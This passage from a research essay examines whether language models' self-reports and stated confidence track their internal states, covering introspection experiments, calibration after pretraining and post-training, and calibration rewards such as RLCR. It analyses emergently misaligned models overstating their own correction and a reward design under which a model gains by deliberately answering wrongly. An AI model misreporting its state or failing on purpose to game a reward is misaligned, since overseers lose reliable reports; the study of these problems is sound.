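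Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had many false alarms and couldn't distinguish injected states from normal ones. The checkpoint after direct preference optimization (DPO) was the first that could, and it had almost no false alarms. To find out why, they trained the SFT checkpoint in different ways, using 5,000 preference pairs for the DPO versions.

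| Further training | Detection minus false alarms (points) | Detected and named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers, staying close to the starting model | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

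The preferred answers alone were therefore not enough, and the model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers. The subject of the data mattered less. Training on any single domain gave a gain of between 3.8 and 14.9 points, and no domain was necessary. Ordinary preference data made the model's reports about its own activations more accurate, which looks like the side effect that the objection predicts.

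Part of the improvement may come from DPO teaching the model to deny injected thoughts by default. A model that always said "no" would score 0, so this change alone could have removed the negative score. Only the 14.4 points above 0 require the model to tell the two cases apart. Macar and colleagues found such a default in another model, Gemma3-27B. Some of its features promote the answer "no", and an injected concept makes the model say "yes" by suppressing them. This pattern was much weaker in the base model. Removing the direction that controls refusals raised detection at one injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. So post-training had apparently helped the model detect injections while also making it less likely to report them.

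The result is weaker evidence about outcome rewards than it first seems. DPO trains on preferences about whole answers, not on outcomes alone. OLMo could already detect injections after DPO, before its reinforcement learning stage began, so that stage can't explain how the ability first arose.

An injected concept also differs from an estimate of success. It is a disturbance that the model never encounters in normal use, and detecting it may only require detecting a mismatch between the activations and the text. A model could do this well and still be unable to tell whether its proof is correct. Macar and colleagues call the setting highly artificial and leave open whether its mechanisms matter for other kinds of introspection.

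The result might still carry over to GRPO if the effect comes from contrast, since GRPO also contrasts better and worse answers to the same question. One could check this by training OLMo's SFT checkpoint with GRPO, without the DPO stage, and repeating the detection test.

### Reports that follow a changing model

Spillover should be more reliable if the report already depends on the computation that produces the behavior. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to give such reports, then examined what happened when the behavior changed. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint and learned to say whether and how its answer would change without the hint. The correct explanations were based on the original model's behavior and stayed fixed throughout training. A penalty kept the model's behavior close to the original,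 but some answers still changed.

When the model's new behavior conflicted with the explanations it had learned from, its reports matched the new behavior in 79% of conflicts on the hint task, 82% on a moral judgment task and 63% on a refusal task. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. Replacing activations in the hint task gave causal evidence for it, since replacements that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions.

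Coupling also extended to behavior the model learned from other data. The researchers taught a model to answer nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy, without any training on those explanations. Its reports also reflected changes in its behavior caused by more realistic data, such as empathetic conversations that made it more sycophantic.

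The effect disappeared when Guo and colleagues removed the penalty for changing behavior. The model's behavior then moved further from the original, and its reports matched the old behavior better than the new. In another experiment, they updated the explanations at every step but deliberately made some wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the explanations agreed with the model's current behavior, and collapsed at 60% or below.

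That threshold may not apply generally. Coupling survived when all the explanations came from Llama-3.1-8B, even though these agreed with the original Qwen model's explanations on only 53% of examples. Llama's wrong explanations may have been less harmful because they were consistent, while those in the threshold experiment were random. A test of different learning rates also gave evidence that agreement isn't the only factor.

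In the two-readout example, training the explanations raises b, so that changes in the feature also change the report. An outcome reward might then improve the reports of a model that has already learned to state its chance of success. But Guo and colleagues used only supervised training, and reinforcement learning might change behavior too much for old labels to remain useful. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, accuracy rose from 44% to 71%. If each question had a fixed label for whether the original model got it right, at least 27% of the labels would be wrong by the end. Agreement would then be at most 73%, close to the level at which coupling failed on the hint task.

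### Descriptions of learned tendencies

Models can also describe tendencies they learned only from examples. In an experiment discussed in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training data contained no such descriptions.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, show that a small change to a model can produce both a behavior and accurate reports of it. They altered a single layer with a rank-1 adapter, which can change the layer's output along only one direction. Models trained this way to make risky choices described the tendency correctly in 100% of responses, and models trained to write insecure code did so in 85%. Adding one fixed vector to the activations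 instead worked about as well. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, likewise find that fine-tuning often amounts to adding a constant vector that steers the model toward a general concept.

This is clear evidence that changing behavior can change reports through shared weights. But a constant vector acts like the assertiveness term c in the toy model, because it shifts the model in the same direction on every question. That is enough for an accurate report of a general tendency, such as "I take risks". Accurate reports of success have to vary from question to question, so they need a coupling like b.

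Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed reports. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 invented characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights for five features like ceiling height, and the training data never stated these weights. After training, the weights the models reported correlated with the weights their choices implied at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models' reports. A single constant vector couldn't easily encode 500 unrelated weights. However, the models may only have learned facts about the characters. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on choices may also teach a model the matching self-description, without the model observing anything about how it decides.

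A smaller experiment shows how such learning could work. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model also became better at giving the assigned word when asked what its first word would be, although it had never seen that question in training. The spillover formula offers a simple explanation. The prediction prompt contains the original question, so the two contexts are similar, and making a word more likely in one makes it more likely in the other. Its predictions would therefore improve even if the model had no separate knowledge of what it will do.

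Reports can also change more than the behavior they describe. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers, which made them broadly harmful, and then on correct answers to reverse this. Across these and similar models trained on code, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. But after the correction, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The smaller models in particular described themselves as almost fully corrected when their behavior was not. The two scales aren't directly comparable, however, and the harmfulness score used the worst of ten responses.

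Outside experiments that deliberately change a model's behavior, self-descriptions contain little information about the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations and found that the predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with actual behavior. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models weren't detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behavior. If post-training generally improved self-reports without targeting them, one might expect better results.

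One of the nine evaluations measured how accurate the models were in different subjects, which is close to asking about their chance of success. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual accuracy when they saw a description of the subject, and 0.43 when they saw the exact questions. The average of other models' predictions about *themselves* had a higher correlation, 0.62. The models mostly found the same subjects hard, so there was little for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar also suggest why a report about a single question might be easier to improve than one about a general tendency. A model may represent its response to one prompt in the activations that produce it, but no single set of activations contains how often it behaves a certain way across many prompts.

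### A direct test

In a direct test, researchers would train a model with an outcome reward, never ask for its confidence during training, and measure whether its reports improve along with its internal estimate. They could train several copies from the same checkpoint. One copy would lose points for wrong answers and could abstain, so that a better estimate would increase its reward. Another would earn 0 for both wrong answers and abstentions. A third would get the same rewards as the first, shuffled among the answers to each question, to control for changes that come from training in general.

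At several points in training, the researchers would ask each copy, in a separate conversation, how confident it is in its own current answers and in a fixed set of answers written before training. The fixed set is needed because the model's errors could become easier to spot during training, which could make its reports look better even if its way of judging answers had not changed. A probe on the same activations would measure the internal estimate. Another model could rate the same answers to show whether an improvement reflected something about the trained model or only how hard the questions looked.

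If improvements in the estimate carry over to the reports, the first copy's reports should separate right answers from wrong ones better as its probe improves, and the gain should be larger than in the copy with shuffled rewards. If only the probe improves, the reports probably don't depend on the part of the estimate that training sharpened. If stated confidence rises equally for right and wrong answers, training has made the model more assertive. The researchers could also calculate the inner products between the answer and report gradients before each update to see whether the first-order formula predicts the changes in the reports, and which answers cause them.

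## The link between states and words learned in pretraining

Spillover can improve a report only if the report already depends on the state that training improves. Pretraining may have created this dependence. People tend to write "I think" or "I'm not sure" when they are more likely to be wrong, so a model that learns to predict their text may learn to connect its own uncertainty with the same words. Reinforcement learning would then only have to preserve the connection, which it might do even if the reward doesn't depend on the report.

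### How predicting text could create the link

Suppose half the questions in the training text are easy for the people answering them and half are hard. Writers put "I think" before 10% of their answers to the easy questions and 50% to the hard ones. A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones does best by giving "I think" a probability of 30% at the start of every answer.

Now suppose the model has an internal state, high or low, that matches the difficulty for the writer 80% of the time. Giving "I think" a probability of 18% in the high state and 42% in the low state lowers the model's average loss by about 0.05 bits per answer. This reduction is tiny, but it is available repeatedly during pretraining.

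The saving depends on how well the model's uncertainty matches the writer's. If the match falls from 80% to 60%, the saving shrinks to about a ninth of its size, and at 50% it disappears. It also depends on what other cues the model has. If the writer's style or earlier hedges already predict the next "I think", the model's own state adds nothing.

The link is probably weaker for percentages than for phrases like "I think". Few people state their chance of being right as a number, and those who do often pick round numbers and are badly calibrated. Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave answers close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

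### Whose doubt the model learns

The main objection is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what some writer would say, so the doubt it learns to express is the writer's rather than its own. Shiller argues in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* that a model therefore needs a good picture of people more than of itself. If one Reddit user asks another what they notice when they introspect, the right continuation depends on the second user. Nothing in training gives the model a reason to treat "I" as referring to itself, so even a model that could introspect might not do so when writing in the first person.

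*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) raises a similar doubt about models with no special training in self-reporting. When such a model writes "I am in pain", it may be imitating people who wrote the same thing, or repeating what human raters rewarded. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives an example. When asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do.

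Pretraining is more likely to link words to internal states for doubt about a factual question than for pain or creativity, because the model and the writer face the same question. A writer whose knowledge is similar to the model's will hesitate over roughly the same questions that the model is uncertain about. The model already has to weigh the possible answers to predict the next words, and using the result to predict the writer's hesitation may take less computation than working out separately what the writer knows.

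Shiller allows that models might get good at imitating people by becoming like them, but considers this very speculative. He also accepts that assessing one's own uncertainty doesn't require full introspection, and the counterargument needs only this weaker ability. In one of his examples, you can say whether you would agree that Lincoln was the 14th president just by considering whether he was. Similarly, weak evidence for an answer could lead a model to write "I think" even if nothing in the model represents the model itself as unsure.

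This reply works less well when the model's information differs from the writer's. A large model is trained on far more text than anyone could read, so a forum user may hesitate over a date that appears many times in its training data. A specialist, meanwhile, may state flatly a fact about which the model is uncertain. On such text, a model that relied on its own uncertainty would predict the hedges badly, and training would push it to represent the writer's knowledge instead. Some newer training text may narrow the gap. Perez and Long point out that models now learn from text written by other AI models, such as shared ChatGPT conversations, and that what a model would say itself could help it predict this text.

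### Calibration before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provided the first strong evidence that pretrained models carry usable information about their own errors. The paper tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration considerably worse.

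These are probabilities of answers, not statements about confidence. In a second test, which is closer to a report, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding solved examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration, not discrimination, which suggests that the model already connected its evaluation with the word "True" and learned from the examples what scale to use. But the question is about the world, and the model has no way to know that it wrote the answer, so the test fits Shiller's Lincoln example better than it fits introspection.

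The same work found that models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but adjusting the sampling temperature mostly fixed this. Temperature divides all the model's scores by the same number. Suppose training doubles the gap between the scores of two options, so that a 70% preference becomes 84%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and restores the 70%. Since this simple correction works, much of the information about uncertainty must have survived training, with only its scale changed.

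*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) cites this result and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that RLHF can harm calibration, since it moves probability onto preferred answers instead of matching how often each answer occurs. It also finds that the stated confidence of several RLHF models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. One would expect this if a reward distorts the probabilities of the answers it scores and has less effect on the words that follow.

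The harm done by preference training seems to depend on the training that came before it. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that calibration improved during pretraining, and that three epochs of RLHF did no significant further damage to a model that was already instruction-tuned. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased.

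*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibration. The study sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose that when this share is 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by about 0.03 bits per question by shifting some probability away from that answer whenever the share is 70%. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, but only if the model represents how its answers will be distributed before it starts to write, since otherwise it can't tell which questions to adjust.

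This partly answers Shiller's objection, because predicting other people's text rewards a kind of self-knowledge. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only some steps of the argument, but their experiments support it. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered without first reasoning were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were typically overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained with DPO was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

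Base models also lost calibration on mathematics when they reasoned before answering. On grade-school problems they became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples. A model usually can't predict which answer a long solution will reach, so it can't adjust its first words to match. Pretraining therefore gives less reason to expect a good estimate at the start from models that reason at length.

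None of this shows that a model can *state* its uncertainty. A model that answers "Paris" in 70 of 100 samples and "Lyon" in the other 30 may be perfectly calibrated in this sense, even if it adds "I'm certain" every time.

### Information first, reports later

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a model's activations contain with what the model reports at several points in pretraining. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked it which sentence had been altered. On the same trials, they tested whether a linear probe could identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer. Guessing would be right one time in nine.

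| Stage of pretraining | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Reporting can therefore arise without post-training, but it appears later than the information does. The probe was already above chance before training began, at 37.2% accuracy, so the architecture alone carries some trace of the disturbance to the end of the prompt.

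The late improvement may partly reflect a better understanding of the question, because a model trained on only 8.4 billion tokens, a tiny part of its training text, may not be able to answer many questions. The comparison also favors the probe, which learned from 288 labeled trials while the model got no examples. The gap between the probe and the model depends heavily on the setting. These results come from a large disturbance at the first layer. The researchers chose this setting after looking at many others because the base model's answers were most accurate there. With the disturbance at layer 6, the base model located only 37.7% of the altered sentences, compared with 83.1% for the probe.

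This test differs from the one in which preference training produced reliable detection of injected concepts. In that test, the model had to say *whether* something had happened, so a general tendency to say yes or no mattered much more. Choosing among nine sentences may only require finding the one that stands out, so Rubin and colleagues warn that success does not necessarily mean a model has broad access to its own computation. Still, human text contains no reports of injected vectors, so the base model must have adapted words it had learned for other purposes.

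### Whether the words follow the model's own state

If pretraining ties words to a model's own state, the model's reports should describe it better than they describe other models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each model preferred one sentence or word over another, both directly from the probabilities it gave them and by asking it, for example, which sentence was better English. Then they compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

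On grammar, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once the researchers accounted for similarity, the answers predicted the model's own probabilities no better than those of other models. When copies of OLMo 2 differed only in their random starting weights, each copy's answers predicted the other copies' probabilities about as well as its own. The results were much the same for word prediction, even on random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make the models agree.

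This is good evidence against a general ability to report probabilities, but weaker evidence against an ability to report doubt. People don't write about the probability of a sentence the way they write about being unsure of a fact, so pretraining had less opportunity to link sentence probabilities to words. Song and colleagues also note that larger or closed models might behave differently.

Tests of whether models can predict their own correctness also find little self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly, without showing them the answer. It reports that the two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's successes, and also at predicting Llama's.

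But if two models mostly fail on the same questions, either can predict the other's failures from its own. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) argues that this could hide real self-knowledge, and that a fair test uses questions on which the models differ. Kadavath and colleagues had already run such a test on two models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They first fine-tuned each model to estimate its chance of knowing an answer. The two models' estimates averaged 0.46 and 0.48 on questions that only the model making the estimate got right, and both averaged 0.41 on questions that only the other model got right. So each model had a little information specific to itself.

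Another approach is to search the training data for the source of the words, which Perez and Long suggested as a check on self-reports. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked models for an answer and then for the probability that it was right. For each response, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence. They estimated each example's influence by comparing its gradient with the response's gradient, much as in the spillover formula.

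For OLMo2-13B, the examples about the subject had the greater influence only 0.78 times as often as the examples about confidence. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42. Post-training raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others, but generally did not move it across 1, which suggests that pretraining largely determines which kind of example has more influence. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments with phrases such as "I'm sure" that suggest the same kind of imitation.

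The method is rough, though. The ratios hardly changed when the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation (0.75 instead of 0.78 for OLMo2-13B). They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the measure depends little on the particular number a model gave. Also, an example that shares only the word "confidence" with a question might still have taught the model to connect that word with its own uncertainty.

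Experiments on activations give the strongest evidence that some link exists. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models such as Gemma 3 27B evaluate an answer as they write it, store the result at the first position after the answer, and retrieve it when asked for their confidence. The stored information explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained. Zhao and colleagues, however, conclude that the circuit they found responds to the answer a model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows that a model can state different levels of confidence in separate attempts that reach the same answer. Stated confidence evidently depends on some internal state, but in finished models that state often predicts correctness poorly. These experiments also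 can't show how much of the link formed during pretraining.

### When the estimate moves and the words stay

An accurate link between states and words can become inaccurate when training changes how often the model is right in each state. In the two-state toy model with accurate reports, the model says "90%" in the high state and "30%" in the low one, and is right that often. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 95% in the high state and 70% in the low state, but the same states still produce the same words, the model will say "30%" for answers that are usually right. Its overall accuracy would rise from 60% to 82.5%, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.21. With updated reports, the score would improve to 0.13.

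In this example, the link between state and word stayed intact, but how often each state leads to a right answer changed. A reward for correct answers doesn't update the words to match. The same process helps an overconfident model by raising its accuracy toward its stated confidence. This probably happened in Fan and colleagues' experiment on mathematics, where accuracy rose and stated confidence barely changed.

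The estimate can also move within the network. If training builds a better estimate in new features and the model uses it to decide when to check or restart, its words may still depend on the old features. Xu and colleagues found partial overlap between value coordinates before and after RLVR, which is consistent with both continuity and change. Guo and colleagues found that a model's reports similarly lagged behind its behavior when they let the behavior change freely.

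### What a penalty for leaving the starting model preserves

Some training set-ups penalize a model for drifting from the starting model, but this penalty protects something slightly different from the inherited link between states and words. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training under this constraint as "redistributing probability mass within the pre-trained distribution".

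Let π₀ be the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. If the penalty is the usual one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Split the response y into a report q and everything before it, h. When the reward depends only on h, the factor exp(R/β) is the same for every report that could follow, so it cancels:

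π*(q | h) = π₀(q | h)

The best policy therefore gives the report that the starting model would have given after reading the same text. The penalty preserves the relation between reports and text, but not between reports and the trained model's current estimate.

When training improves the model's internal estimates, they can differ from the numbers the starting model would write. Suppose the model learns a method of proof that works 90% of the time, and that the starting model, shown such a proof, would usually write "30%" as the chance that it is correct. The trained model may have an internal estimate near 90%, but the penalty for departing from the starting model still favors "30%", and the more accurate report earns no reward to offset the penalty. The trained model would then give the user the starting model's estimate.

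A real model only approximates this best policy, and changes to its answers can still affect its reports. Without the penalty, the reports are freer to follow the new estimate but also to drift from it.

### Estimates without ready words

Some of what a model might learn to estimate has no counterpart in human writing. A model trained with a limit on response length could learn to track its chance of finishing in time, and a coding agent could learn to predict whether its program will pass certain tests. People write about deadlines and failed tests, but not from the position of a model producing a response or a program. Kadavath and colleagues describe the general problem as a limitation of their work, because pretraining is a form of imitation and the most interesting questions about honesty concern things a system knows that people don't.

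A model that lacks words for one of its states may use words that mean something else. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini about its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Gemini usually denied having one and sometimes confused it with body temperature. When the prompt explained that it had a temperature, Gemini correctly described a low setting as low, but it did so by judging the style of its own text. In the example given for a high setting, its reply was wrong. Temperature is a setting outside the network, not an estimate in its activations, so this shows only how a model handles an unfamiliar question about itself.

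A model may become able to report a new estimate. OLMo 3 could report which sentence had been disturbed, although nobody had written about such disturbances from experience. If a new estimate of success uses some of the same features as ordinary doubt about facts, the model may also use "I'm not sure" to express it. If the estimate uses different features, the model has no words for it from pretraining, and rewarding correct answers doesn't directly train the model to find any.

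## Rewarding the stated estimate itself

Developers can also reward the report directly. The zero-gradient proof then no longer applies, because some reported numbers receive more reward than others, and training pushes the model toward the numbers that receive the most. Whether those numbers are accurate depends on the reward.

### Raters and reward models

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects the output of reward models used in preference training. They took pairs of better and worse responses and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad.

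Suppose such a reward model gives "90%" 0.2 more reward than "30%" in both states of the toy model. If the model starts out equally likely to say either, the gradient on "90%" is +0.05 in both states. This pushes the model to say "90%" even when it is right only 30% of the time.

Leng and colleagues point out that ordinary preference data rarely include requests for a confidence score. Reward models therefore get little training on when a high score is appropriate, and may favor high scores because they generally favor answers that sound confident.

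The trained models state higher confidence. On commonsense questions, two preference-trained models gave mostly top scores, while their predecessors, which had only supervised fine-tuning, used more of the scale. But the bias toward high numbers can't fully explain this. In the controlled runs, calibration and AUROC got worse even though the prompts for standard PPO training never asked for a confidence score. There were almost no stated scores to reward, so rewards for other features of the responses, such as a confident tone, probably changed the scores through shared weights.

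Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to give high numbers more reward after good responses and less after bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

where r̂ is the reward for the response without its number, Δ is a running average of past rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. With PPO-M, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on grade-school mathematics was 6.4 percentage points lower than with standard PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

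PPO-C rewards the model for shifting its stated confidence in the right direction, but not for stating the right number. The adjustment is linear in s, so the model earns the most by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average reward and 0% whenever it expects a below-average one, never by stating an accurate figure such as 70%. In both methods, a "good" response is one that a judge prefers, which may not be correct.

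### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and a report that is off by 0.2 adds 0.04 to the expected penalty.

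The error must be squared for the best report to equal p. Without squaring, the expected absolute error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p). This is linear in q, so the best report is 0% whenever p is below one half and 100% whenever p is above it.

Damani and colleagues combine the Brier score with a reward for correctness in a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. On average this comes to

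p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is its chance of being right. This reward rises with p, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose correctness is easier to predict.

This isn't true of every reward for calibration. A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%. In the toy model's low state, where its best attempt is right 30% of the time, the average rewards are:

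| Reward | Best attempt, "30%" | Deliberately wrong, "0%" |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0 |

The logarithmic score is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no lower limit, so it can outweigh the reward for correctness. If the two are weighted equally, a model would score higher by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success was below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if the correctness reward has enough weight.

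*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids this problem by not training the answers. The model first writes an answer, which becomes a fixed part of the prompt. The reward trains only the confidence that follows, a whole number from 0 to 10. The tokens of a deliberately wrong answer would therefore receive no reward.

### What scoring rules achieve

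The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, and Rewarding Doubt with the untrained model. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B.

| Method and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, question answering | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| RLCR, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
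| Rewarding Doubt, trivia | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| Rewarding Doubt, questions with several answers | 25.5% → 24.8% | 0.53 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.69 |

Both methods improved calibration and discrimination with little or no loss of accuracy. Much of RLCR's gain came from lowering stated confidence overall. On question answering, its Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that stated "62%" after every answer would score 0.24, so only about 0.03 of the improvement required distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

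On trivia, Rewarding Doubt achieved much better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.86. A probe fitted to the model's activations reached 0.82, so the stated number had become at least as informative as the probe. Models trained with PPO-M and PPO-C did poorly on the same test, with calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36 and AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54. They were also less accurate, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it fits the concern that rewards based on preferences don't teach models to state the right number.

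The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When they asked the correctness-trained model for the same analysis, its calibration error on question answering fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the RLCR model, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below that of the correctness-trained model.

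### When the right number is too rare to learn

A proper scoring rule can still fail if the model almost never states the number that has the highest average reward. In the toy model's low state, the average Brier reward is −0.57 for "90%" and −0.21 for "30%". By the softmax formula, the gradient on "30%" is π(1 − π) × 0.36, where π is the probability that the model says "30%", so the gradient is close to zero when the model rarely says it.

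| Chance of saying "30%" | Gradient on "30%" | Groups of eight with at least one "30%" | Steps of size 1 to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | over 99% | – |
| 10% | 0.03 | 57% | about 20 |
| 2% | 0.007 | 15% | about 80 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.8% | about 1,400 |

The reward is equally clear in every row, but the model learns from it much more slowly when "30%" is rare. If all eight answers in a group come with "90%", the group contains no evidence that "30%" would have been better.

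Real models start out in a similar position. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. During training its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise, and it kept using only a few different confidence values for each question. A model can lower its calibration error without raising its AUROC by changing the confidence it usually states, for example from "95%" to "80%", for right and wrong answers alike.

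The benchmark results are more favorable to RLCR. Across eight sets of mathematics problems, AUROC averaged 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.73 after training on correctness alone. But the trained model's confidence responded weakly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of problems than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Starting with scores concentrated in a narrow range doesn't always prevent learning, either. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model also mostly gave scores of 8 or more at first, but it learned to use a much wider range. Their method trains only the confidence and allows just eleven values, which may make the rarer ones easier to find.

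### Supervised training first

Wang, Luo and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to make the model use the whole scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30% of the responses to a question are right, the target is 65% for the right ones and 15% for the wrong ones. The average target is still 30%, so 30% remains the best single estimate for the question under a proper scoring rule.

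The model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore pick equal numbers of examples for each target value. They train the model to state the target confidence after both right and wrong answers, but to imitate the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

The targets are less accurate for individual responses. Suppose half the responses to a question are right, but the reasoning in one of them makes it 90% likely to be correct. Its expected target is only about 70%, because the question's success rate lowers it. Reinforcement learning can correct this later, since RLCR scores each number against the result of that particular answer.

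| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

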